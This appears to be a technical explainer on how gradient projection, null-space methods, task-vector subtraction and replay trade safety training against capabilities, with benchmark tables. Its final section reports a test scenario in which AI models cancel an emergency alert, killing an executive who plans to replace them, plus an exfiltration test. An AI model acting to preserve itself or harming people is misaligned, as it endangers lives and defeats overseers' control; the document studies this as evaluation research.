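To first order, the loss stays the same if the change $\Delta$ is perpendicular to its gradient $g_i$, that is, if $g_i\cdot\Delta = 0$. An ordinary training step is $\Delta = -\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This step usually has some component along $g_i$.

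OGPSA removes that component. With one gradient for helpfulness ($g_1$) and one for truthfulness ($g_2$), it first constructs two perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same plane:

$$u_1 = \frac{g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{g_2 - (g_2\cdot u_1)\,u_1}{\lVert g_2 - (g_2\cdot u_1)\,u_1\rVert}.$$

It then subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies in this plane, the capability subspace:

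$$\tilde g = g - (g\cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g\cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

The training step becomes $-\eta\tilde g$. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions perpendicular to both general gradients, this one reduces the safety loss fastest. Because the gradients change as the model trains, OGPSA recalculates the subspace every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

The guarantee covers only small steps and the losses on two small datasets.

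### How projection can shield a behavior

The same formula shows what the protection costs. An unprotected step reduces the safety loss by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, and a projected step by about $\eta\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2$. If $c$ is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the capability subspace, then

$$\frac{\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = 1-c.$$

The more the gradient for removing an unwanted behavior overlaps with the capability subspace, the less each step can change that behavior.

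An example model has two parameters and one skill whose gradient is $(1, 0)$, so raising the first parameter damages the skill. The table shows one training step with $\eta = 0.1$ against three unwanted behaviors whose gradients all have length 5.

| Gradient for removing the behavior | Unprotected step | Projected step | Fall in behavioral loss, unprotected | Fall in behavioral loss, projected | Share kept |
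|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | (0.3, −0.4) | (0, −0.4) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| (−4, 3) | (0.4, −0.3) | (0, −0.3) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| (−5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, shielding is complete because removing the behavior requires raising the first parameter, which projection prevents. In the other rows, projection slows the change but doesn't stop it, because the second parameter can keep moving. A developer who sees a low retained share after a short run might therefore get more of the improvement by training longer.

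OGPSA also blocks steps that would help the skill. If the gradient were $(3, 4)$, an ordinary step would lower both losses, but the formula would still remove the first component. Other methods project only when the two gradients conflict, meaning $g\cdot g_i$ is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with the roles reversed: it removes the conflicting part of the user's task gradient to protect the model's existing safety.

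OGPSA removes only two directions at a time from a space with about eight billion dimensions. A random gradient would barely overlap with them, so any real drawback to removing them implies that safety training and general abilities depend on some of the same directions.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found this kind of overlap in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed each model most, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Removing those directions from the fine-tuning update made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. In separate runs on only mathematics or only harmful data, keeping just those directions preserved more of the learned skill or harmful behavior than keeping random ones. This evidence for shielding is indirect, because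 the subspaces came from alignment updates instead of capability gradients and were often much larger than OGPSA's.

### Llama 3.1 after DPO

DPO without protection made Llama much harder to jailbreak but severely damaged its instruction following. The retained shares below are calculated from the StrongReject scores.

| Training | StrongReject | Retained share | IFEval | MMLU | XSTest | Stereotype |
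|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.59 | – | 67.28 | 71.07 | 88.50 | 89.85 |
| DPO | 97.66 | 1 | 41.22 | 66.21 | 81.00 | 70.31 |
| DPO with general data | 57.28 | 0.02 | 64.51 | 71.36 | 63.00 | 90.42 |
| DPO, then averaging | 73.22 | 0.40 | 63.36 | 70.36 | 88.00 | 88.89 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.89 | 0.71 | 63.77 | 71.57 | 95.00 | 75.86 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.35 | 0.75 | 58.99 | 69.64 | 82.50 | 72.41 |

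General data, averaging and OGPSA all restored IFEval scores to between 63 and 65. The highest and lowest scores differ by about six of the benchmark's 541 prompts. But the models kept about 2%, 40% and 71% of the improvement on StrongReject, respectively. A release gate with a five-point tolerance on IFEval would pass all three and reject the unprotected model.

Choosing the model with the best capability scores would be even worse, because that model is almost as easy to jailbreak as it was before training. It is the model trained with general data, which scores an average of 50.0 on the six general benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for the original, 49.2 for the OGPSA model and 48.5 for the averaged model.

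These three methods rank the same on WildChat. Unprotected DPO raised refusals from 15.8% to 42.8%. OGPSA kept 84% of that gain, averaging kept 56%, and general data kept none.

### Other training stages and contrary results

The next table gives the retained share on StrongReject for every combination of model and training stage, again calculated from the published scores.

| Protection | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Llama, SFT then DPO | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SFT then DPO |
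|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Averaging | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| OGPSA | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| LoRA | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 1.09 |

General data and averaging lost more than a third of the improvement every time. General data lost nearly all of it only with DPO, so the Llama result above is an extreme case.

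LoRA's high shares are misleading because it often failed to protect capabilities. After SFT and DPO, Llama scored 43.25 on IFEval without protection and 16.82 with LoRA. The LoRA runs used a learning rate 100 times higher than the others, which is common practice but may explain why the models changed so much.

OGPSA's result for Qwen with DPO contradicts the simple geometric account. Unprotected training raised StrongReject from 44.83 to 63.60, while OGPSA raised it to 72.64. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller Qwen 2.5 models, where OGPSA beat plain DPO by 4.6 points at three billion parameters and 5.2 points at half a billion. With SFT, OGPSA scored slightly below unprotected training at all three sizes. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be noise. Recalculating the subspace more often also raised the StrongReject score, from 65.04 with an update every 10 steps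 to 72.64 with one every 5 and 80.59 with one every 2.

To first order, projection can only slow the fall in the training loss. But that loss compares prewritten answers, and StrongReject grades the model's own answers to jailbreaks it did not train on. Perhaps DPO can reduce its loss through broad changes, such as making many kinds of answers less likely, and projection makes it learn something more specific to harmful requests. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

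The Stereotype scores are another exception. DPO made Llama less safe here, reducing its refusals from 89.85% to 70.31%. General data, which had blocked the improvement against jailbreaks, restored refusals to 90.42%. OGPSA recovered only a little of the loss.

The choice of reference data affects what OGPSA protects. In SFT on Qwen, unprotected training lowered SimpleQA from 3.33% to 0.79%. Using only the truthfulness data raised it to 3.70% but lowered StrongReject by 4.4 points. Using only the helpfulness data did not lower StrongReject but left SimpleQA at 1.16%. This fits the geometry, since the direction that protected SimpleQA more also blocked more of the safety training.

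However, 200 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K restored the SimpleQA score to 3.44% without worsening the StrongReject result, although they contain none of the facts SimpleQA tests. The model may have begun declining questions it could answer. If so, any data that favors answering would counteract the problem. Azarbal and colleagues' examples protected behavior only on closely related topics, so the two studies' results conflict on how far such protection extends beyond the examples' topics.

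### How far to trust the comparison

UltraFeedback may have taught Llama to comply with harmful requests. With general data added to DPO, the XSTest score fell from 88.50 to 63.00, well below the score after unprotected DPO. If the general data had only prevented DPO from changing the model, the score would have stayed near 88.50.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide supporting evidence in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on people's preferences for helpful answers, and the share of harmful AdvBench requests that it answered rose from 1.36% to 37.41%. Qwen 2.5's share barely changed after the same training, from 1.28% to 1.47%. Replaying mathematics problems, or general data that includes refusals, might therefore have kept more of Llama's safety improvement.

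The amount of general data matters too. Sun and colleagues added as many general examples as safety examples, but the general ones are much longer and make up about 84% of the input tokens in the SFT run for which they report costs. They report only one mixing ratio and one averaged model per run. A smaller share of general data or less averaging would probably have kept more of the safety training. A fair ranking would vary the strength of each method and compare safety at equal capability. The Llama DPO results happen to come close to such a comparison, because three methods ended with nearly the same IFEval score.

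Part of the unprotected model's improvement may also be undesirable. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect StrongReject score and fails IFEval. Llama with LoRA comes close to this after SFT and DPO, scoring 99.93 on StrongReject and 16.82 on IFEval. If plain DPO caused some indiscriminate refusals, a protection that removed only those would have a retained share below 1 even though it had not protected any harmful behavior. None of the ten benchmarks directly measures refusals of harmless requests.

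The results have no error bars. For what appears to be the same OGPSA run, the paper lists a score of 89.97 on a general helpfulness test in one table and 87.07 in others. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, including the one between OGPSA and LoRA on StrongReject for Llama with DPO. Noise is unlikely to explain the gaps of 12 to 29 points between general data, averaging and OGPSA.

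The paper's headline measure, the average gain, needs more caution because it is the mean percentage change across the ten benchmarks, so a tiny absolute change counts heavily when the starting score is low. For Llama after SFT and DPO, OGPSA increases the average gain from 19.74% to 32.98%. The entire increase comes from SimpleQA, where the score is 3.28% with OGPSA and 0.28% without it. On the other nine benchmarks together, OGPSA does slightly worse than unprotected training by this measure.

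### Projection in other safety training

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with and without a projection method called PCGrad and averaged the results over three training runs. They used 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, and calculated the capability gradient from 500 MMLU questions. They trained only one type of matrix in the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens. Each cell gives the average score before training, after plain SFT, and after SFT with projection. The retained share is calculated from the safety scores.

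| Model | Capability | Safety | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.10 / 36.78 / 59.71 | 67.22 / 90.61 / 89.76 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.89 / 49.91 / 74.14 | 57.33 / 88.67 / 77.04 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.47 / 26.07 / 38.59 | 50.11 / 73.03 / 58.94 | 0.39 |

Projection recovered most or all of the lost capability in every model, but it removed anywhere from almost none to more than half of the safety improvement. On the hardest test, which disguises harmful requests, Mistral kept only 14% of its safety gain. The ranking of the models also differs from Sun and colleagues' results, where Qwen kept more of its gain than Llama with DPO. Developers therefore can't assume that the share kept with one model or training method will be similar with another.

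Cai and colleagues argue that the conflict is concentrated in certain attention heads, the small units that make up an attention layer. Their conflict score for a head $h$ is

$$C(h) = \frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{util}})}{2}\; e^{\,r_{\text{util}}-r_{\text{safe}}}.$$

The first factor is large when the head's safety and capability gradients point in opposite directions. In the exponent, $r_{\text{util}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are the head's percentile ranks for how much disabling it changes the model's accuracy and refusals, respectively. Cai and colleagues then trained only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores.

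On Qwen, this gave a retained share of 0.77 and a capability average of 73.29, so it kept more safety than projection at almost the same capability. But most of the capability benefit came from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter of the heads gave a capability average of 70.47, compared with 49.91 for training all of them. Choosing the heads by conflict score added 2.8 points.

Sun, Liu and colleagues address shielding directly in *SAVeR²* (2026). They train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and warn that projection can "heavily truncate the safety gradient". They give the share of the gradient's squared length that remains after projection as $1/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ grows as the safety and reasoning gradients become more opposed. For the gradient $(-3, 4)$ in the example above, $\gamma$ is 0.5625 and the share is again 0.64.

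To keep $\gamma$ small, they calculate the reasoning gradient only from the examples that conflict least with safety training. For a seven-billion-parameter model, scores were higher with this version of projection than without it: 99.57 versus 98.93 on StrongReject, 93.06 versus 90.60 for accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, and 78.01 versus 68.66 on a test of whether the model's reasoning recognizes risks. Projection therefore did not measurably reduce safety here. But StrongReject had almost no room to rise, and leaving out the most conflicting examples reduces protection for the skills most at odds with safety training.

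The benchmarks for mathematics, coding and knowledge also did not detect a serious side effect of the safety training. In three tests of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.67% for the original model to 47.67% after training. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training data, the rate was 22.33%. The projection could not prevent these refusals because the reasoning data did not represent the ability to recognize a harmless request.

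### NSPO: preserving a layer's outputs

Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), the method that Niu and colleagues developed, protects the outputs of the model's layers instead of the loss on general data. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, and let each column of $K$ be the layer's input for one token of general text. The layer's outputs are $WK$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

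$$(W+\Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK,$$

so the outputs for that text don't change. If the updates to all layers satisfy this condition, the whole model behaves exactly as before on those tokens.

To find such updates, NSPO decomposes $KK^{\top}$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that reflects the size of the general inputs' components along it. It keeps the directions with eigenvalues below a small threshold as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and replaces the layer's gradient $G$ with $G\hat U\hat U^{\top}$. The protection is approximate because the kept eigenvalues are small but rarely zero.

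Niu and colleagues computed the protected directions from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with rewards from a separate safety classifier. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, NSPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, NSPO |
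|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Safety improved substantially on both models, and only Llama's AlpacaEval score fell by more than a point. These results look better than OGPSA's, but the two studies used different training algorithms, safety tests and versions of Llama.

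Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning without projection. With no protection, it produced strong safety but a significant loss of general ability. Adding a KL penalty limited that loss but severely weakened the safety training, whereas NSPO produced strong safety while limiting the loss. The paper gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it is unclear how strong a penalty NSPO outperformed.

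Varying the size of the protected space directly tests the geometric account. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold protects more directions and leaves fewer for safety training. As Niu and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.005 and then 0.0005 on Qwen, the average rate of harmful answers across six tests rose from 4.2% to 4.4% and 4.7%, compared with 9.3% before training. This rise fits the account's prediction but is small. They also report that a larger sample of general data weakens safety, but their average harmful-answer rates show no steady trend, at 4.1% with 512 examples, 4.9% with 1,024 and 4.5% with 2,048.

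NSPO may work well for refusals because harmful requests produce inputs that differ from those of mathematics and code, so an update can change the model's response to a harmful request without changing its other outputs. Flattery would be harder to remove because, as with KL anchors, a protected sample that included flattering conversations would preserve the flattery.

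## Subtracting toxicity from a model's weights under a benchmark limit

A developer can also reduce an unwanted behavior without training the model against it. To remove toxicity this way, the developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text. The difference between the copy's parameters $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ and the original ones is the task vector for toxicity, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original model:

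$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau.$$

If training on toxic text raised a parameter from 0.40 to 0.50, then subtraction with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the original 0.40 to 0.35. Subtraction moves the weights past the original, away from the toxic copy, whereas weight averaging produces a model between two trained ones.

Larger values of $\lambda$ usually remove more toxicity but also do more damage to other abilities. The developer therefore increases $\lambda$ only until performance on a control benchmark drops to a set limit. If the model is still toxic at that point, the limit has kept the developer from removing the rest.

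### Detoxifying GPT-2

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced this method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and tested it on three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained the toxic copies on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1.

The researchers used perplexity on Wikipedia articles as their control. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest one that left perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's.

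To measure toxicity, they generated 1,000 texts from each model and counted those a classifier rated toxic. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial", which makes toxic continuations more likely. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic copy | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
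| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | More than 10 billion |

Subtraction removed five sixths of the toxic outputs and stayed within the limit. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left more toxicity and exceeded the limit.

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make toxic comments less probable, eliminated toxic outputs but left the model unable to predict ordinary English. The loss on a comment has no upper bound, so training can keep changing the parameters long after the toxicity is gone. A task vector comes from ordinary training, which converges. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges and concludes that it is less prone to removing too much.

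However, the comparison is unfair to gradient ascent, because only subtraction had a coefficient that the researchers could reduce to meet the limit. In separate experiments with image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the gradient-ascent model with the original, which gave a better tradeoff than subtracting the task vector.

Subtraction worked less well on the smaller models. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, and the second change is small enough to be noise. GPT-2 Small's perplexity rose by only 0.1, and the search stopped at $\lambda = 1$, so the perplexity limit may not be why some toxicity remained.

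In the image experiments, subtracting a skill's task vector reduced the model's accuracy more when fine-tuning had improved that skill more. The method is therefore weaker against entrenched behaviors. If a model already shows a behavior strongly, further training on it adds little, and the task vector gives a less clear direction for removing it. GPT-2 Large was an easy case by this standard, because fine-tuning raised its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%.

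### Plain subtraction on Llama 2

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, tested subtraction on Llama-2-7B as a baseline for their method. They built the toxic task vector from Jigsaw, another dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, copied this baseline into their own results and argued that subtraction fails because a toxic task vector contains more than toxicity.

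The table combines results from both papers. On the two toxicity tests, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, lower scores are better. The controls are GSM8K, MMLU, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and TydiQA (questions in several languages). Damirchi and colleagues made two edited models, one for each toxicity dataset, so their row has two scores for each control.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TydiQA | Control average |
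|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 35.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 31.5 |
| Subtracting the unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 14.9 and 14.5 | 37.8 and 36.3 | 39.5 and 39.7 | 44.4 and 48.1 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 | 34.9 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 47.9 | 35.6 |

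Plain subtraction removed two thirds of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but barely changed the ToxiGen score, and it lowered the BBH score by 8.9 points. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that it fails to reduce toxicity effectively, which is true only of ToxiGen. DPO did better on both toxicity tests and lost almost no capability, but Damirchi and colleagues leave it out of their comparison.

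### Separating toxicity from shared knowledge

Toxic text also follows English grammar and the conventions of online discussion. A model fine-tuned on it adjusts to all of these, so subtracting the whole task vector weakens them along with the toxicity. Damirchi and colleagues therefore look for the part of the toxic vector that also appears in the task vectors of unrelated models, and subtract only the rest.

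They work on one layer at a time. Let the matrix $W_1$ be the toxic task vector's change to a layer and $W_2$ the change from some other training. Each matrix can alter the layer's output only in certain directions. A singular value decomposition, $W_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^{\top}$, finds these directions and lists them as the columns of $U_i$. The matrix

$$P_i = U_iU_i^{\top}$$

then projects any vector onto them. A direction common to both changes passes through both projections intact, so it is an eigenvector of $P_1P_2$ with eigenvalue 1. A direction that only one of the changes uses, and that is perpendicular to everything in the other, gives 0.

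Real task vectors never line up perfectly, so the researchers count every eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. The eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between the closest matching directions, which puts the cutoff at about 23 degrees. With the shared directions as the columns of $Z$, the toxic change splits into

$$W_{\text{shared}} = ZZ^{\top}W_1, \qquad W_{\text{unique}} = W_1 - W_{\text{shared}}.$$

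Suppose a layer has three outputs. The toxic change affects the first and second, and training on physics affects the first and third, so the first output is the only shared direction. If one column of the toxic change is $(3, 4, 0)$, its shared part is $(3, 0, 0)$ and its unique part is $(0, 4, 0)$. Subtracting the unique part leaves the first output unchanged, which preserves anything in it used for both physics and toxicity.

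This method applies gradient projection to a finished edit instead of a training step, and it has the same limitation, which is that any toxicity in the shared directions stays in the model. It also depends on the task vectors being reasonably concentrated. If $W_2$ could change the output in every direction, all of $W_1$ would count as shared and nothing would be left to subtract.

Damirchi and colleagues used ToxiGen to make one toxic copy of Llama-2-7B and RealToxicityPrompts to make another. They compared each copy with public versions that other people had trained on data such as chat, clinical notes, physics problems and questions about the Roman Empire. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxic copy lowered the ToxiGen score from 79.1 to 32.1. This is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original score, though they describe it as a 47% reduction.

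A release gate that allowed the control average to fall by up to two points would reject plain subtraction, which lost 4.4 points, but pass both decomposed edits, which lost 1.7 and 1.2. A two-point limit on each benchmark would reject the decomposed edits too, because one lost 3.7 points on TydiQA and the other lost 2.7 on BBH.

### Does isolation explain the difference?

On GPT-2 Large, plain subtraction stayed within the limit and left little toxicity. On Llama 2, it worsened results on the controls and still left most of the ToxiGen score, while a more selective subtraction did much better on both. This suggests that a limit's effect depends on how well the developer has isolated the unwanted behavior, though several other explanations are possible.

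The most serious difference is in the training data. The plain vector came from Jigsaw comments, whereas Damirchi and colleagues trained their toxic copies on the same datasets they used for testing. Their vectors might therefore have matched the tests better even without the decomposition. A fair comparison would subtract those same vectors whole, at a range of coefficients, but their table doesn't include this.

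Two other experiments do support the decomposition, because they vary it while keeping the toxic training the same. Comparing the toxic vector with more models removed more shared material from it, and control scores then fell more slowly as the coefficient grew. Control scores were worst with only two models. Raising the eigenvalue cutoff too far left more shared material in the vector, and control scores dropped sharply at high coefficients.

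An edit can also look successful on one toxicity test and nearly useless on another. GPT-2's test used one mildly provocative opening, and fewer than 5% of the original outputs were toxic. ToxiGen gives the model several hateful statements about a group to continue, and Llama 2 usually continued with more hateful text. In experiments by Wang, Yue and colleagues, crude edits lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score but barely lowered the ToxiGen score. Their method, Model Surgery, trains a classifier to find a direction for toxicity inside the model, then changes the 16,384 weight vectors most opposed to it. When they changed randomly chosen vectors instead, RealToxicityPrompts still fell from 51.4 to 15.0, but ToxiGen fell only to 74.5.

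Llama 2's high initial toxicity could also have contributed. The model already scored 79.1 on ToxiGen, which left fine-tuning little room to increase its toxicity, and Ilharco and colleagues expect subtraction to work badly in this situation. But the decomposed edit started from the same model and removed most of that toxicity, so a high starting score does not rule out success.

Model size is a weaker explanation because subtraction worked better on larger GPT-2 models. Based on size alone, the result on Llama 2 should have been better.

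The two studies did not apply the same limit. Wang, Yue and colleagues report that plain subtraction raised Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1.59, from 6.10 to 7.69. That model would have failed the limit used for GPT-2. Meeting the limit would have required a smaller $\lambda$, which would probably have protected BBH but left even more toxicity. The GPT-2 study did not test reasoning or knowledge, so its edit may have caused losses that perplexity did not reveal.

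Isolation probably explains part of the difference. The Llama 2 results show that a limit that stops one edit can still allow a better one. It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from the decomposition and how much from better-matched data.

### The cost of removing the last of a behavior

Image classification shows more clearly what happens as a developer keeps increasing $\lambda$. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, edited models that classify an image by comparing it with written labels. They removed one skill at a time, such as reading traffic signs, and used two general image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, as controls.

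Their method measures how fine-tuning changes the similarity between sample images and labels, then calculates a change to the model's last layer that produces the opposite shift. Unlike plain subtraction, it does not depend on matching parameters, so the fine-tuned model can have a different architecture from the edited one. The table gives average accuracy over 160 such edits. The last column shows how many points of CIFAR-100 accuracy were lost for each further point of removal, compared with the row above.

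| $\lambda$ | Removed skill | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 cost per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 71.5 | – |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 71.9 | 63.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 58.9 | 47.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 34.2 | 21.6 | 3.1 |

The first 22 points of removal lowered the CIFAR-100 score by less than one point, while the last eight lowered it by 25. Park and Cho explain that their calculation includes no term for abilities that should be preserved, so once the skill is mostly gone, a larger $\lambda$ mainly changes everything else. They recommend the smallest $\lambda$ that removes enough of the skill. For GPT-2, Ilharco and colleagues instead choose the largest $\lambda$ that the control allows. The two rules choose the same $\lambda$ only if the limit is reached just as the behavior becomes acceptable. With a looser limit, Ilharco and colleagues'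 rule would damage the model while removing very little more of the behavior.

The choice of control benchmark can also determine which method passes a gate. When the fine-tuned and edited models had the same architecture and starting weights, plain weight subtraction lowered the score by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.6 on ImageNet. Park and Cho's method, at $\lambda = 1$, lowered the scores by 2.7 and 4.2 points, respectively. With a tolerance of three points, plain subtraction would pass only on ImageNet and Park and Cho's method only on CIFAR-100, so a gate that tested both benchmarks would reject both methods.

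### Behaviors that resist subtraction

Some behaviors may be too entangled with others for any coefficient to work well. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, subtracted each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer, from a model that controls a simulated robot. At $\lambda = 1$, five of the skills nearly disappeared, while the other skills kept a little over half of their normal success rate. Three resisted removal, and two of those still succeeded every time. Subtracting either of the remaining two destroyed every skill the robot had.

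The researchers then chose a separate $\lambda$ for each of the five removable skills and tested the robot from new starting positions. The success rate for all five removed skills stayed at zero. The other skills kept 52% of their normal success rate on average, but this ranged from 78% after one edit to 4% after another. The alignment between two skills' task vectors did not predict which skills would survive.

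Subtracting several task vectors did more damage. When the researchers removed two skills together at a reduced $\lambda$, success on the skills they wanted to keep fell to 10%. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* warns that similar losses build up when developers remove one body of knowledge after another from a language model.

A removed skill can also return. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested retraining on one skill and found signs that subtraction had masked the skill rather than erased it, so that further training could quickly restore it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that passes its toxicity test after subtraction could fail it again after the next round of fine-tuning.

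## Qwen3-32B: when replay keeps a trained behavior and when it erases it

Further training can bring back a behavior that a developer has removed, even when its purpose is to protect capabilities. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. The training made it much less likely to cause harm in simulated scenarios, but also lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 22 points. Replay recovered nearly all of that loss. The new behavior persisted when replay was mixed into the behavioral training, but replay afterwards erased it.

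### The impermanence training and its tests

The behavioral training comes from Model-Spec Midtraining, a method Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. A model specification, or spec, is a document that sets out how a model should behave. The full method first trains the model on synthetic documents (midtraining), then fine-tunes it on example answers that reflect the spec. Li and colleagues did not report capability scores for the resulting models.

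The spec is a philosophy centered on impermanence. Claude Opus wrote 9,963 examples, each with a chain of reasoning and an answer that approaches the prompt from this perspective. For the replay experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy skipped midtraining and used only SFT on these examples.

De la Fuente and Conmy measured the result with two of Li and colleagues' tests for self-interested misbehavior, called murder and exfiltration. The murder test probably comes from a scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. There, an AI model manages email at a fictional company, and an executive who plans to replace it becomes trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. The model can cancel the automatic alert to emergency services, which would kill the executive and prevent the replacement. Anthropic calls the setup extremely contrived, but five of the ten models it reports on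 canceled the alert in more than 80% of runs. Exfiltration means moving data out of a system without permission, but De la Fuente and Conmy don't describe the scenario used in that test.

Each model took the murder test 300 times, in three versions with different goals, and the exfiltration test 300 times. A text-pattern search and then a Claude Sonnet model graded the murder test responses. An earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had counted about twice as many murders, and its error varied from model to model. Results also varied between testing sessions, so small differences between models mean little. In one comparison, an apparent gap of 8.3 points shrank to 0.2 when the researchers tested both models together.

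### Two replay runs with similar GPQA scores

The replay set consisted of 2,956 general instructions unrelated to impermanence. Qwen3-32B had answered them before the behavioral training, with its usual long reasoning, so this was on-model data. These answers made up about 23% of the training examples in the mixed run.

The harmful-choice rate in the table is the mean of the murder and exfiltration rates. The retained share is calculated from that rate, with behavioral training alone as the unprotected run.

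| Version of Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | Harmful-choice rate | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 | – |
| Behavioral training alone | 0.48 | about 0.02 | 1 |
| Replay added afterwards | 0.71 | 0.41 | about 0 |
| Replay mixed in from the start | 0.69 | 0.04 | about 0.95 |

A release gate with a five-point tolerance on GPQA would reject the model that had only behavioral training and pass both replay models, even though one of them makes harmful choices about as often as the original model. Answering a graduate-level chemistry question doesn't depend on whether a model would cancel an emergency alert, so the gate can't distinguish the two replay models. The gate also compares each new version with the original model, so a version that has fully reverted to the original will always pass.

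A developer who chose between the two versions by GPQA score alone would release the one that had lost the trained behavior. The scores differ by five of the 198 questions, which is well within the noise.

The mixed-replay result is fairly solid. Across three runs with different random seeds, the murder rate averaged 0.054 with a spread of 0.014. A single run that trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA showed the same pattern. Mixed replay raised GPQA from 0.505 to 0.652, while the harmful-choice rate rose only from 0.013 to 0.048.

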